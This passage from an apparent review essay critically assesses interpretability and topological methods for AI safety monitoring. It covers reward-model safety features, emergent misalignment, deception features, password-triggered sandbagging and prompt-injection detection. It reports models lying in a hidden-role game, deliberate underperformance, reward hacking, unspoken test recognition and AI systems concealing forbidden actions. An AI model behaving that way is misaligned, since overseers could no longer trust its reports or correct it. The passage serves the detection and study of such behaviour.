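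The way the features were selected could separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. A reward model has to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, so its activations probably differ along some common direction. Features with large positive scores would tend to point one way along it, and features with large negative scores the other way. If two decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with that direction and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is 0.16, or −0.16 if one of them points the opposite way. Unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so this difference is enough to produce two distinct groups. Plotting features with equally large scores that GPT-4o considered irrelevant to safety could show how much of the boundary comes from selection.

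The second stage of training could have drawn the features together. When an SAE learns from an activation vector x, the reconstruction error pushes the decoder vector of each active feature i in proportion to

fᵢ(x) (x − x̂)

The error x − x̂ is the same for every feature active on that token, so they all move in the same direction. Features active on the same safety text share many of these updates, which inactive features don't receive. If two orthogonal decoder vectors of length 1 each gain a component of length 0.5 in a shared direction, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.2. A plot of the same features before the second stage would show whether they were already close together.

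Many features in this dictionary may concern safety. GPT-4o also rated 100 random features, and its ratings were spread fairly widely over the scale from 1 to 5, though one would expect most features of a general dictionary to get a 1. If a large part of the dictionary is somehow related to safety, the positions of 32 hand-picked features are weak evidence of where the rest are.

UMAP can make weak clusters look strong, and placing 32 labels at random in a graph with 400 nodes would produce one or two apparent groups. The similar plots from four models add little evidence, because the researchers used the same procedure for all of them.

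The colours in the plots are also misleading. Feature 1472 ranks first, with a score of 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active on chosen responses as on rejected ones. It therefore counts as safe, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Feature 11702 counts as unsafe, although GPT-4o and a human annotator both described it as active on text about avoiding harm. In one of its examples, a user asks for tips on performing a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected response refuses because this would be unsafe. The preference data penalise needless caution, so a feature for cautious language can get a negative score.

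### What the data-editing experiments add

Shi and colleagues have better evidence that the 32 features are related to safety. They used the features to score each preference pair by how much safer the chosen response looked than the rejected one. They then swapped the two responses in the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data, and tested them on a standard benchmark. The table shows results for the smaller of two Llama models with 5% of pairs swapped.

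| How the swapped pairs were chosen | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| By features from an SAE without the second stage | 73.8 | 88.0 |

The 32 features picked out pairs that mattered for safety but hardly affected ordinary chat. The second stage of SAE training made the most difference when few pairs were changed. Swapping 0.5% of pairs lowered the safety score to 83.1 with the second stage, but only to 91.1 without it. Shi and colleagues also tried to improve the data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs. Removing 4% raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. The gain was small, but random removal never raised the score above 93.0.

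These results support the list of features but are not evidence that the features form a cluster, because each pair's score adds up activations and ignores how close the decoder vectors are. To test for a cluster, the researchers could replace the 32 features with close neighbours that GPT-4o did not pick. If scoring with those neighbours selected equally damaging pairs, that would be evidence for a cluster. The experiment changes the training data rather than the features, so it mainly shows that the features activate on safety-relevant text.

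In a small direct test, the researchers took one feature for refusing and discouraging harm and multiplied its activation by five. The reward for the chosen response rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The rise in the safety pairs is modest evidence that the feature has a causal effect on the reward. Multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so the near-zero change in the chat pairs shows only that the feature is mostly inactive there.

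### Persona features tested by intervention

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a causal group of features without looking for a cluster. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* studies what happens when someone fine-tunes GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance. The model starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank.

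To find the features responsible, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o:

1. Run 44 test prompts through the original model and nine misaligned versions, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take the top 1,000 and add each one's decoder vector to the original model's activations, one feature at a time.
3. For the 40 that cause the most misalignment, find the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
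4. Keep the ten with the strongest effect, and test whether subtracting them makes the misaligned models behave better.

These ten features could produce misalignment in the original model and suppress it in the misaligned ones. The strongest, which the researchers call the toxic persona, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It is also active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, especially those that ask the model to play a role. The change in its activity correctly distinguished misaligned from aligned models in every model tested.

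The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which also scored zero on the main misalignment test. The feature therefore has a topic, tracks bad behaviour and helps to cause it.

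It is less clear whether the ten features form a group geometrically. Their decoder vectors are significantly more similar to one another than random ones, and the four closest all relate to sarcasm. But all ten push the model towards malicious answers, so they probably share a direction, and that alone would make them more similar than random features. A comparison with the other 990 candidates would be more informative. The ten also have different effects. Turning up the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while turning up a satire feature did lead to factual errors.

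A map of the dictionary might not have revealed this group. The group includes features for scathing reviews, conflict in fan fiction and first-person narrative, so a search for labels about deception or harm would probably miss most of it. On a map of decoder vectors, the sarcasm features would presumably sit among other sarcasm features unrelated to misalignment. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning narrowed the search far more efficiently. It worked even without prompts chosen to bring out misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100.

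The researchers point out that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could readily reproduce and grade it. A map might be more useful when nobody knows what to test for. One test of whether location helps would be to steer GPT-4o with the 50 nearest neighbours of the toxic persona feature, and with 50 other features whose activity rose by a similar amount. If the neighbours caused misalignment more often, a map could shorten the search for causal features.

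### Deception labels that miss lies

Features labelled as deception did badly when researchers tested them on actual lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted a party game in which one player wins by hiding their role. Each model received an invented transcript of the game up to the sixth round, where the other players demand to know which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

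The researchers then checked which Gemma Scope features were active when the model lied. The features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The game is about a secret role whether or not the model lies, so this feature may respond to the topic rather than to lying. Comparing its activity on honest answers from the same game would show whether it tracks lying.

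Steering Llama 3.3 70B was no more successful, though the researchers tried more than 100 features with labels related to deception. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the model still claimed to be a snail while secretly leading the slugs. With the same tool, the researchers could stop the model from mentioning bananas by turning down a feature for bananas. Steering therefore worked in general, but removing a word from a model's answers may be easier than changing its strategy.

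DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the samples are small. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a cluster of features labeled as deception as the mechanism behind lies. Features with other labels could still form a causal group, like the one OpenAI researchers found by choosing features by their effects. The failure may also be partly due to how SAEs divide concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that if several features together cover a curved shape, changing just one pushes the activations off the shape. Changing the whole group together might work where changing single features fails.

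The same researchers did find clear clusters in a second experiment, which used 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information. In t-SNE plots of SAE activations, cases where the model made the trade were separate from cases where it refused. Each point in these plots is a case, not a feature, so the plots are not evidence of a deception region in the dictionary. They also separate cases by whether the model made an illegal trade, which is different from whether it lied about it. The features that differed most between trades and refusals concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The researchers think these features capture patterns of ethical decision-making. A simpler explanation is that the text around a trade order differs from the text around a refusal.

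A dictionary can nevertheless contain information about lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares two sets of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, on Gemma-2-27B. One set uses the model's ordinary activations, and the other uses SAE features from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE probes detected lies about as well overall, though slightly worse on most datasets. They did better in some tests where pressure to cause harm was mixed up with deception.

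A probe can use any feature, whatever its label. If the probes detect lies while the features labelled as deception do not activate, the signal is probably in features with other labels, although the two studies used different models and different lies. The features with the most weight in a good probe would be sensible candidates for a tracking group, and researchers could check whether they are close together in the decoder cloud or the co-activation cloud. The probe would need to be trained on lies and honest answers about the same subjects, because otherwise it might have learned the topic instead.

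### Hidden objectives and unsafe inputs

An auditor can use a dictionary successfully without knowing whether its features form groups. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to identify an objective hidden in a language model. One team prompted the model to show "potentially concerning behaviors" and noted which SAE features activated. The team then looked at the training examples that activated the same features and quickly identified the objective.

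This worked because the features led the team to the relevant training data, where it could read what the model had learned. The features' labels mattered little, and the features did not have to cause anything. An auditor who got stuck could also search a feature's neighbours. This is a realistic use for a map of features, and it does not require claiming that hidden objectives have their own region.

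A method from September 2026 does use clusters for safety, but they are clusters of texts. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, wanted to detect unsafe inputs without any unsafe examples to learn from. They describe each safe text by its SAE activations and divide the safe texts into clusters with k-means. The simpler of their two detectors then makes a list of the features most often active on safe texts. For a new text, it finds the nearest cluster centre and adds up the differences in activation over the listed features only:

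score(x) = Σ_{i in list} |fᵢ(x) − μᵢ|

where μᵢ is the average activation of feature i in that cluster. A high score means that the text is unusual.

They tested their detectors on six models and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one (chance is 0.5). The simpler detector scored between 0.76 and 0.94, and a probe trained on labelled unsafe texts scored between 0.97 and 0.99. A standard baseline that measures distance from the safe data as a whole, without dividing it into clusters, scored between 0.76 and 0.91. The advantage over this baseline was small for most models, but on GPT-oss-20B the baseline scored 0.84, the simpler detector 0.90 and the other detector 0.92.

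The simpler detector probably uses few features for danger, if any. A feature specific to weapons or fraud is seldom active on safe text, so it is unlikely to be on the detector's list. The detector therefore measures how much a text differs from ordinary text. This could help with new kinds of attack, but it doesn't show why a text was flagged, and it may flag harmless text that is merely unfamiliar.

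Unsafe texts tended to land in a few of the safe clusters, so Chen and colleagues could use a small amount of labelled data to adjust the scores for each cluster, which improved detection considerably. This is a practical benefit of grouping, but it doesn't show how the dictionary is arranged.

### Monitoring at the laboratories in late 2026

There is little public evidence that laboratories relied on feature dictionaries as their main monitors in late 2026, and none that they used topological maps of those dictionaries, though they may have undisclosed internal tools. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that SAEs could be part of an early-warning system for misalignment, and their results made a good case for trying. But much of the field was moving towards other methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical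 problems directly in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. By December 2026, it was focusing on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Another was that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why.

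*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool in which one language model turns an activation vector into a written description and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. The two models train together to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Auditing agents with this tool also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

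This approach describes one activation vector at a time, so there is no fixed dictionary of millions of features to organise into a map. An overseer still has to decide which activations to examine and whether to believe the descriptions.

Some safety work may not need a trained tool. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) chose individual neurons in open-weight models by the passages that activate them and by their contribution to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

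## What the topology of activations shows about attacks and harmful text

The most developed safety research based on topology studies point clouds of inputs rather than features, where each point is a model's activation vector at the last token of one prompt. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) used such clouds to track how models rearrange ordinary prompts from layer to layer, and found a middle phase in which relations between prompts stay stable. Later studies test whether attacks change the cloud's shape.

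### Six models and two kinds of attack

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study and covers two attacks. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document that the model reads on a user's behalf. The second attack is a form of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which someone fine-tunes a model to answer certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contains a password.

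The prompt injection experiments used a public collection of about 62,000 inputs, some clean and some poisoned with an extra instruction, and activations from six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The sandbagging experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 3,347 questions, and compared each model's locked state (no password) with its unlocked state.

They analysed one layer at a time:

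1. Draw 64 random subsamples of 4,096 activation vectors from the clean inputs and 64 from the poisoned ones.
2. Compute the Vietoris–Rips barcode of each subsample in dimensions 0 and 1.
3. Summarise each barcode in 41 numbers. Of these, 35 describe how the bars' births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios are distributed. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy (how evenly the total is spread over the bars), for each dimension.
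4. Drop any number that has a correlation above 0.5 with one already kept. For Mistral, this left between four and nine.
5. Train a logistic regression on 70% of the barcodes to tell clean from poisoned, and test it on the other 30%.

The classifier made no mistakes in any of the six models, at any layer tested.

### Topological compression

Fay and colleagues call the difference between the two classes topological compression. In poisoned clouds, the points are further apart, and the loops are fewer, form at larger scales, and last longer. "Compression" refers to the smaller variety of loops, even though the cloud itself expands.

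The pattern was fairly consistent for prompt injection. Points were further apart in all six models. The number of loops fell throughout four of them, but it rose in the last layer of the smallest model and had no clear direction in the largest. Loops lasted longer everywhere except in the last layer of Mixtral.

For sandbagging, the claim of one shared signature is much weaker. In Llama 3 8B, loops formed at larger scales in the locked state in every layer tested. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern in its early layers but the reverse from the middle layer on. In its last layer, loops formed 14.6 units later in the unlocked state, a difference about as large as the 14.7-unit shift from prompt injection in the same layer. Llama would contradict the pattern if the unlocked state were counted as the attacked one because it has the secret trigger. The classifier still separated the two states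 perfectly in both models, but this shows only that they differ somehow. Every unlocked prompt contains the password, which may be enough to change the last token's activations. Adding some other word of similar length would be an easy control.

The longer life of the loops is also weak evidence of a change in shape. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, loops in poisoned clouds formed 18.3 units later on average and lasted only 0.6 units longer. Stretching a cloud would have this effect if its loops lasted about 3% of their birth scale. Stretching can't change the number of loops, so the fall in that number is better evidence. Fay and colleagues also used cosine distances, which ignore the lengths of vectors, to compare how each input's activations changed when the model read the document. In deeper layers, these changes were typically more varied for poisoned inputs, so longer vectors are unlikely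 to be the whole explanation.

### A small test against adaptive attacks

Fay and colleagues also tried attacks from a public competition, including some meant to evade a detector based on activations. They compared Mistral 7B's middle-layer activations on these attacks with those on 100 clean examples written by a language model. The number of loops fell from 12 to 4, and they conclude that the signature persists.

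The test is too small to provide strong evidence, and two of its results weaken it further. The mean death in dimension 0, the most important statistic in the main analysis, fell from 55.4 to 51.7 instead of rising. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few points that merged very early and prefer the median, which rose from 56.1 to 58.9. The clean cloud also had 64 bars in dimension 0, while the attack cloud had 50. Every point starts one such bar, so the attack cloud seems to have had fewer distinct points, which by itself tends to produce fewer loops and wider gaps.

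The median loop in the clean cloud was born at 69.4 and died at 71.6, a death-to-birth ratio of 1.03. In the attack cloud the ratio was about 1.02. Both are well below Damrich and colleagues' cut-off of 1.25, as one would expect from distance concentration. A typical loop is therefore probably not a ring of related prompts, though some of the longest loops may be more robust. Fay and colleagues do not interpret any of the loops.

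### An average spacing between points

For Mistral, the mean death in dimension 0 contributed most to the separation in every layer. Since dimension 0 is single-linkage clustering, this number is the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, or roughly the typical gap between a prompt and its neighbours. Computing it requires no loops or other topology beyond the tree.

Fay and colleagues warn against concluding that loops don't matter. They kept the mean death to represent a block of correlated statistics, many of them about loops, because it came first in the list. That is a fair point about their selection step, but if the spacing predicts most of the loop statistics, it may be able to replace them. One could train the same classifier on the average distance to the nearest neighbour alone and see how much accuracy the full barcode adds.

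Averaging over thousands of points can also make a tiny difference look decisive. Suppose the gap between neighbours averages 1.00 for clean inputs and 1.02 for poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both classes. Guessing the class from a single gap would be right 52% of the time. A subsample of 4,096 points has 4,095 gaps, and if these are roughly independent, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.003, so guessing from the average would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The real difference may be much larger than this, but perfect accuracy on subsamples does not show that it is. In the later layers of Mistral, subsamples of 100 points were enough for perfect classification, which suggests that the difference there is not tiny.

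### Batches and single inputs

Fay and colleagues compared their method with three standard linear classifiers, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activation vectors from Mistral 7B for training. The table shows accuracy on test data.

| Layer | Linear discriminant | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.8875 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
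| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The barcode classifier had a much easier task than the linear classifiers, which undercuts its apparent narrow lead. It decides whether a batch of 4,096 inputs is entirely clean or entirely poisoned, while a linear classifier decides whether a single input is poisoned. A fair comparison would give the linear classifiers whole batches too. A classifier that is right on 87% of single inputs would almost never misjudge a batch of 4,096 by majority vote, unless its errors were strongly correlated.

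A monitor has to classify inputs one at a time, and most of them will be harmless. If 1% of a batch is poisoned, it contains about 41 attacks. In the invented example, these would raise the average gap from 1.00 to 1.0002, which is far too small a change to detect against random variation of 0.003. The barcode would also not show which inputs to block. Computing each barcode takes about 37 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, whereas a linear classifier needs little more than one dot product per input.

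The evidence that linear detection works on new attacks is also better. *Get my drift?* (2024), which introduced the collection of inputs that Fay and colleagues used, compares a model's activations before and after it reads a document. A linear classifier trained on the difference detected injected tasks almost perfectly in a test set unlike its training data. It also recognised kinds of attack absent from training.

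### Do training and test barcodes share inputs?

The training and test barcodes almost certainly share inputs, because the researchers drew all the subsamples from the same pool and then split the resulting barcodes into training and test sets. For each class, 64 subsamples of 4,096 inputs make 262,144 draws. If the 62,000 inputs are split evenly between the classes, each input appears in more than eight subsamples on average. With about 45 training subsamples per class, about 99.8% of the inputs behind a test barcode also contributed to a training barcode.

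This overlap doesn't create a difference between the classes, and it is unlikely to explain perfect accuracy. If both pools of 31,000 inputs came from the same source, with gaps as in the earlier example, chance differences between the pools would let a classifier based on the average gap identify the pool just under 60% of the time. But because of the overlap, the test doesn't measure accuracy on new inputs. To measure that, the researchers would have to divide the inputs before drawing any subsamples, preferably with different kinds of attack on each side. The sandbagging data have only 3,347 questions, too few for 4,096 distinct points from one state unless each question appears in several prompts. Otherwise, the subsamples were either smaller or contained repeats.

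The classes may also differ in ways unrelated to attacks. A poisoned document contains extra text from collections of harmful requests, which can change its length and subject as well as add an instruction. A better control would insert passages of the same length and on the same subjects, but without instructions.

### What the autoencoder baseline measures

Fay and colleagues also ran the linear classifiers on activations first passed through what they call a sparse autoencoder. Logistic regression did much worse on these, with accuracies of 0.74 in layer 1, 0.62 in layer 8 and 0.67 in layer 16. A reader could easily take this as evidence that SAE features lose the traces of an attack.

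Logistic regression's failure on the autoencoder's output doesn't show that probes fail on SAE features, for two reasons. First, this autoencoder compresses the activations from 4,096 dimensions to 128, while the SAEs behind feature dictionaries expand them into more dimensions. Second, the linear discriminant still reached at least 0.995 in every layer after the same compression. A flat boundary between the classes therefore still existed in the 128 dimensions, and logistic regression failed to find it, perhaps because of the data scaling or training setup. Probes on real SAE features have done well elsewhere, as in the lie detection work in *Beyond Liars' Bench*.

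The researchers describe barcodes as a complement to linear methods rather than an improvement on them. Linear probes can separate the classes, and barcodes help explain how the classes differ in shape. The researchers also argue that an SAE treats each activation in isolation and that dictionaries from different models are hard to compare, whereas a barcode needs no shared coordinates. These are advantages for describing an effect across six models. *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026), a paper on analysing incident logs, goes further and calls the result an "adversarial detection framework", which the evidence from batches doesn't support.

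### Measurements closer to a single input

Two smaller analyses by Fay and colleagues are more promising for monitoring, because they give a value for each input.

One analysis treats each coordinate of the activation vector as a point in the plane, positioned by its value in one layer and its value in the next. Most points lie near the diagonal, because consecutive layers are similar, and loops form where some coordinates change a lot. In Mistral, clean inputs had more total loop length in early layers, and poisoned inputs had more from about layer 12. The difference disappeared when the researchers randomly re-paired the coordinates, so it depends on how particular coordinates change between layers. This is a better control than any in the main analysis. The switch happened at about layer 15 or later in Llama 3 8B and did not happen in the Phi-3 model they tested. The reported results are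 averages over 1,000 inputs per class, so it is unclear how well one input's barcode would identify an attack.

The other analysis takes an input's 30 nearest neighbours and measures how their variance is spread over different directions:

LDR = (λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

Here λ₁ is the variance along the neighbours' main direction, and the other terms are the variances along the remaining principal components. A low local dispersion ratio (LDR) means the neighbours lie almost along a line. In the middle layers of a Llama 3 model, the ratio was higher than for clean inputs when the model followed the injected instruction and lower when it refused.

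This is the only result in the study that separates attacks by what the model did. But the ratio was also high when the model ignored the instruction, so it doesn't show whether an attack succeeded. The researchers chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned inputs, so the size of the effect needs checking on new data.

### Mapper and offensive language

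In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) applied Mapper to RoBERTa-Large, an older language model that they fine-tuned to classify tweets as offensive or not. They trained it on part of a set of 10,753 tweets. Five people had labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its official label. The point cloud contains one vector per test tweet, the last-layer activation that the classifier takes as input.

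They drew graphs with six lenses, including two random projections, and used 40 intervals with 30% overlap. They called a connected component pure if at least 90% of its tweets had the same label. The table shows averages over the lenses.

| Agreement between annotators | Components pure in the model's predictions | Components pure in human labels | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 99.5% | 81.8% | 95.4% |
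| 4 of 5 | 98.0% | 54.8% | 82.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 98.0% | 31.5% | 61.5% |

Rair and colleagues conclude that the model's prediction depends on the region a tweet falls in, and that the model is confident even where people disagree. But the high purity in the first column of results is unsurprising, because the classifier computes its prediction from the same vector that gives the tweet its position, so close neighbours will usually get the same prediction. The choice of lens mattered little, and even the two random lenses gave between 94% and 100% purity. This suggests that the result is robust, but also that ordinary clustering would have found much the same.

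Smaller models did much worse, so near-perfect prediction purity was not general. In BERT-Base, only 54% to 69% of components were pure in the model's predictions, depending on how much the annotators agreed. For tweets on which all five agreed, prediction purity and human-label purity were almost equal, at 68.6% and 68.1%. Rair and colleagues say the overall pattern is the same in every model, and the gap between the two kinds of purity was always largest for the most ambiguous tweets.

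The fall in human-label purity mostly reflects the model's accuracy. If a component has one predicted label and the model is right 61.5% of the time, about 61.5% of its human labels will match, well short of 90%. Very small components can still reach 90% by chance. At that accuracy, the human labels in a component of three tweets all agree 29% of the time, while a component of 20 would almost never reach 90%. The clustering allowed groups of two, so the 31.5% in the last row could come largely from tiny components.

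The clustering also leaves out points that fit no group. With the two lenses that best followed the boundary between the classes, it left out 20% to 27% of the tweets after fine-tuning. Rair and colleagues think ambiguous tweets and those near the boundary were more likely to be left out. If so, the graphs look cleaner partly because some of the hardest cases are missing.

The study did find a real problem with the model, which can make very confident predictions about tweets that people disagree on. It gave one tweet a 97.2% probability of being inoffensive, although three of five annotators had found it offensive. Sorting tweets by the model's confidence and the annotators' disagreement would also find such cases. A graph would add something if it showed that these cases share a cause, such as sarcasm, but Rair and colleagues leave that question open.

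### Loops in attention maps

Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, studied a third kind of cloud, in which each point is a token of one prompt. Two tokens are close if the model's attention links them strongly. Working with small models such as BERT, they compared 20 to 50 ordinary prompts per condition with the same prompts plus an adversarial prefix.

They too report topological compression, but they mean shorter-lived loops, while Fay and colleagues found longer-lived ones. In the sandbagging test, the attacked prompts also had more loops at the peak, whereas prompt injection mostly reduced the number in the larger models. The two studies use such different distances that neither result refutes the other, but the results can't both count as evidence for one universal signature of attacks.

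Adding a prefix also makes a prompt longer, which changes the attention between all its tokens. A harmless prefix of the same length would control for this. Most of the models were not built to follow instructions, so the study measures the effect of added text on attention, not the effect of a successful attack.

### How to bring this work to feature dictionaries

The simplest way to connect this finding to feature dictionaries is to run the clean and poisoned inputs through an SAE and compute separate barcodes for the reconstructions x̂ and the errors x − x̂. If the extra spacing appears only in the errors, the dictionary has missed it, and mapping the dictionary's features won't reveal it.

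If it appears in the reconstructions, an analyst can trace it to particular features. The constant b₀ cancels when one reconstruction is subtracted from another, so the squared distance between inputs x and y is

‖x̂ − ŷ‖² = ‖Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)) dᵢ‖²

If the decoder vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the squared distance between the reconstructions of x and y is the sum of (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y))² over all features, which shows how much each feature contributes. Real decoder vectors overlap, sometimes a great deal, as Costa and Tolooshams found, so it is safer to remove a group of features' contributions from every reconstruction and measure how much the spacing between inputs changes.

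The shape of the dictionary becomes relevant only then. The analyst could check whether the responsible features are closer together in the decoder cloud or the co-activation cloud than equally active random features. The analyst could also suppress the responsible features while the model reads poisoned documents, to see whether the model follows fewer injected instructions.

An analyst could also build two co-activation clouds from one dictionary, one using clean documents and the other using poisoned documents. Both clouds contain the same features, so the analyst could see which features gain or lose neighbours under attack. Zigzag persistence, Gardinazzi and colleagues' method, suits this comparison because it follows loops and components through a series of clouds with the same points. Shuffling the clean and poisoned labels among the documents would show how much change to expect by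 chance.
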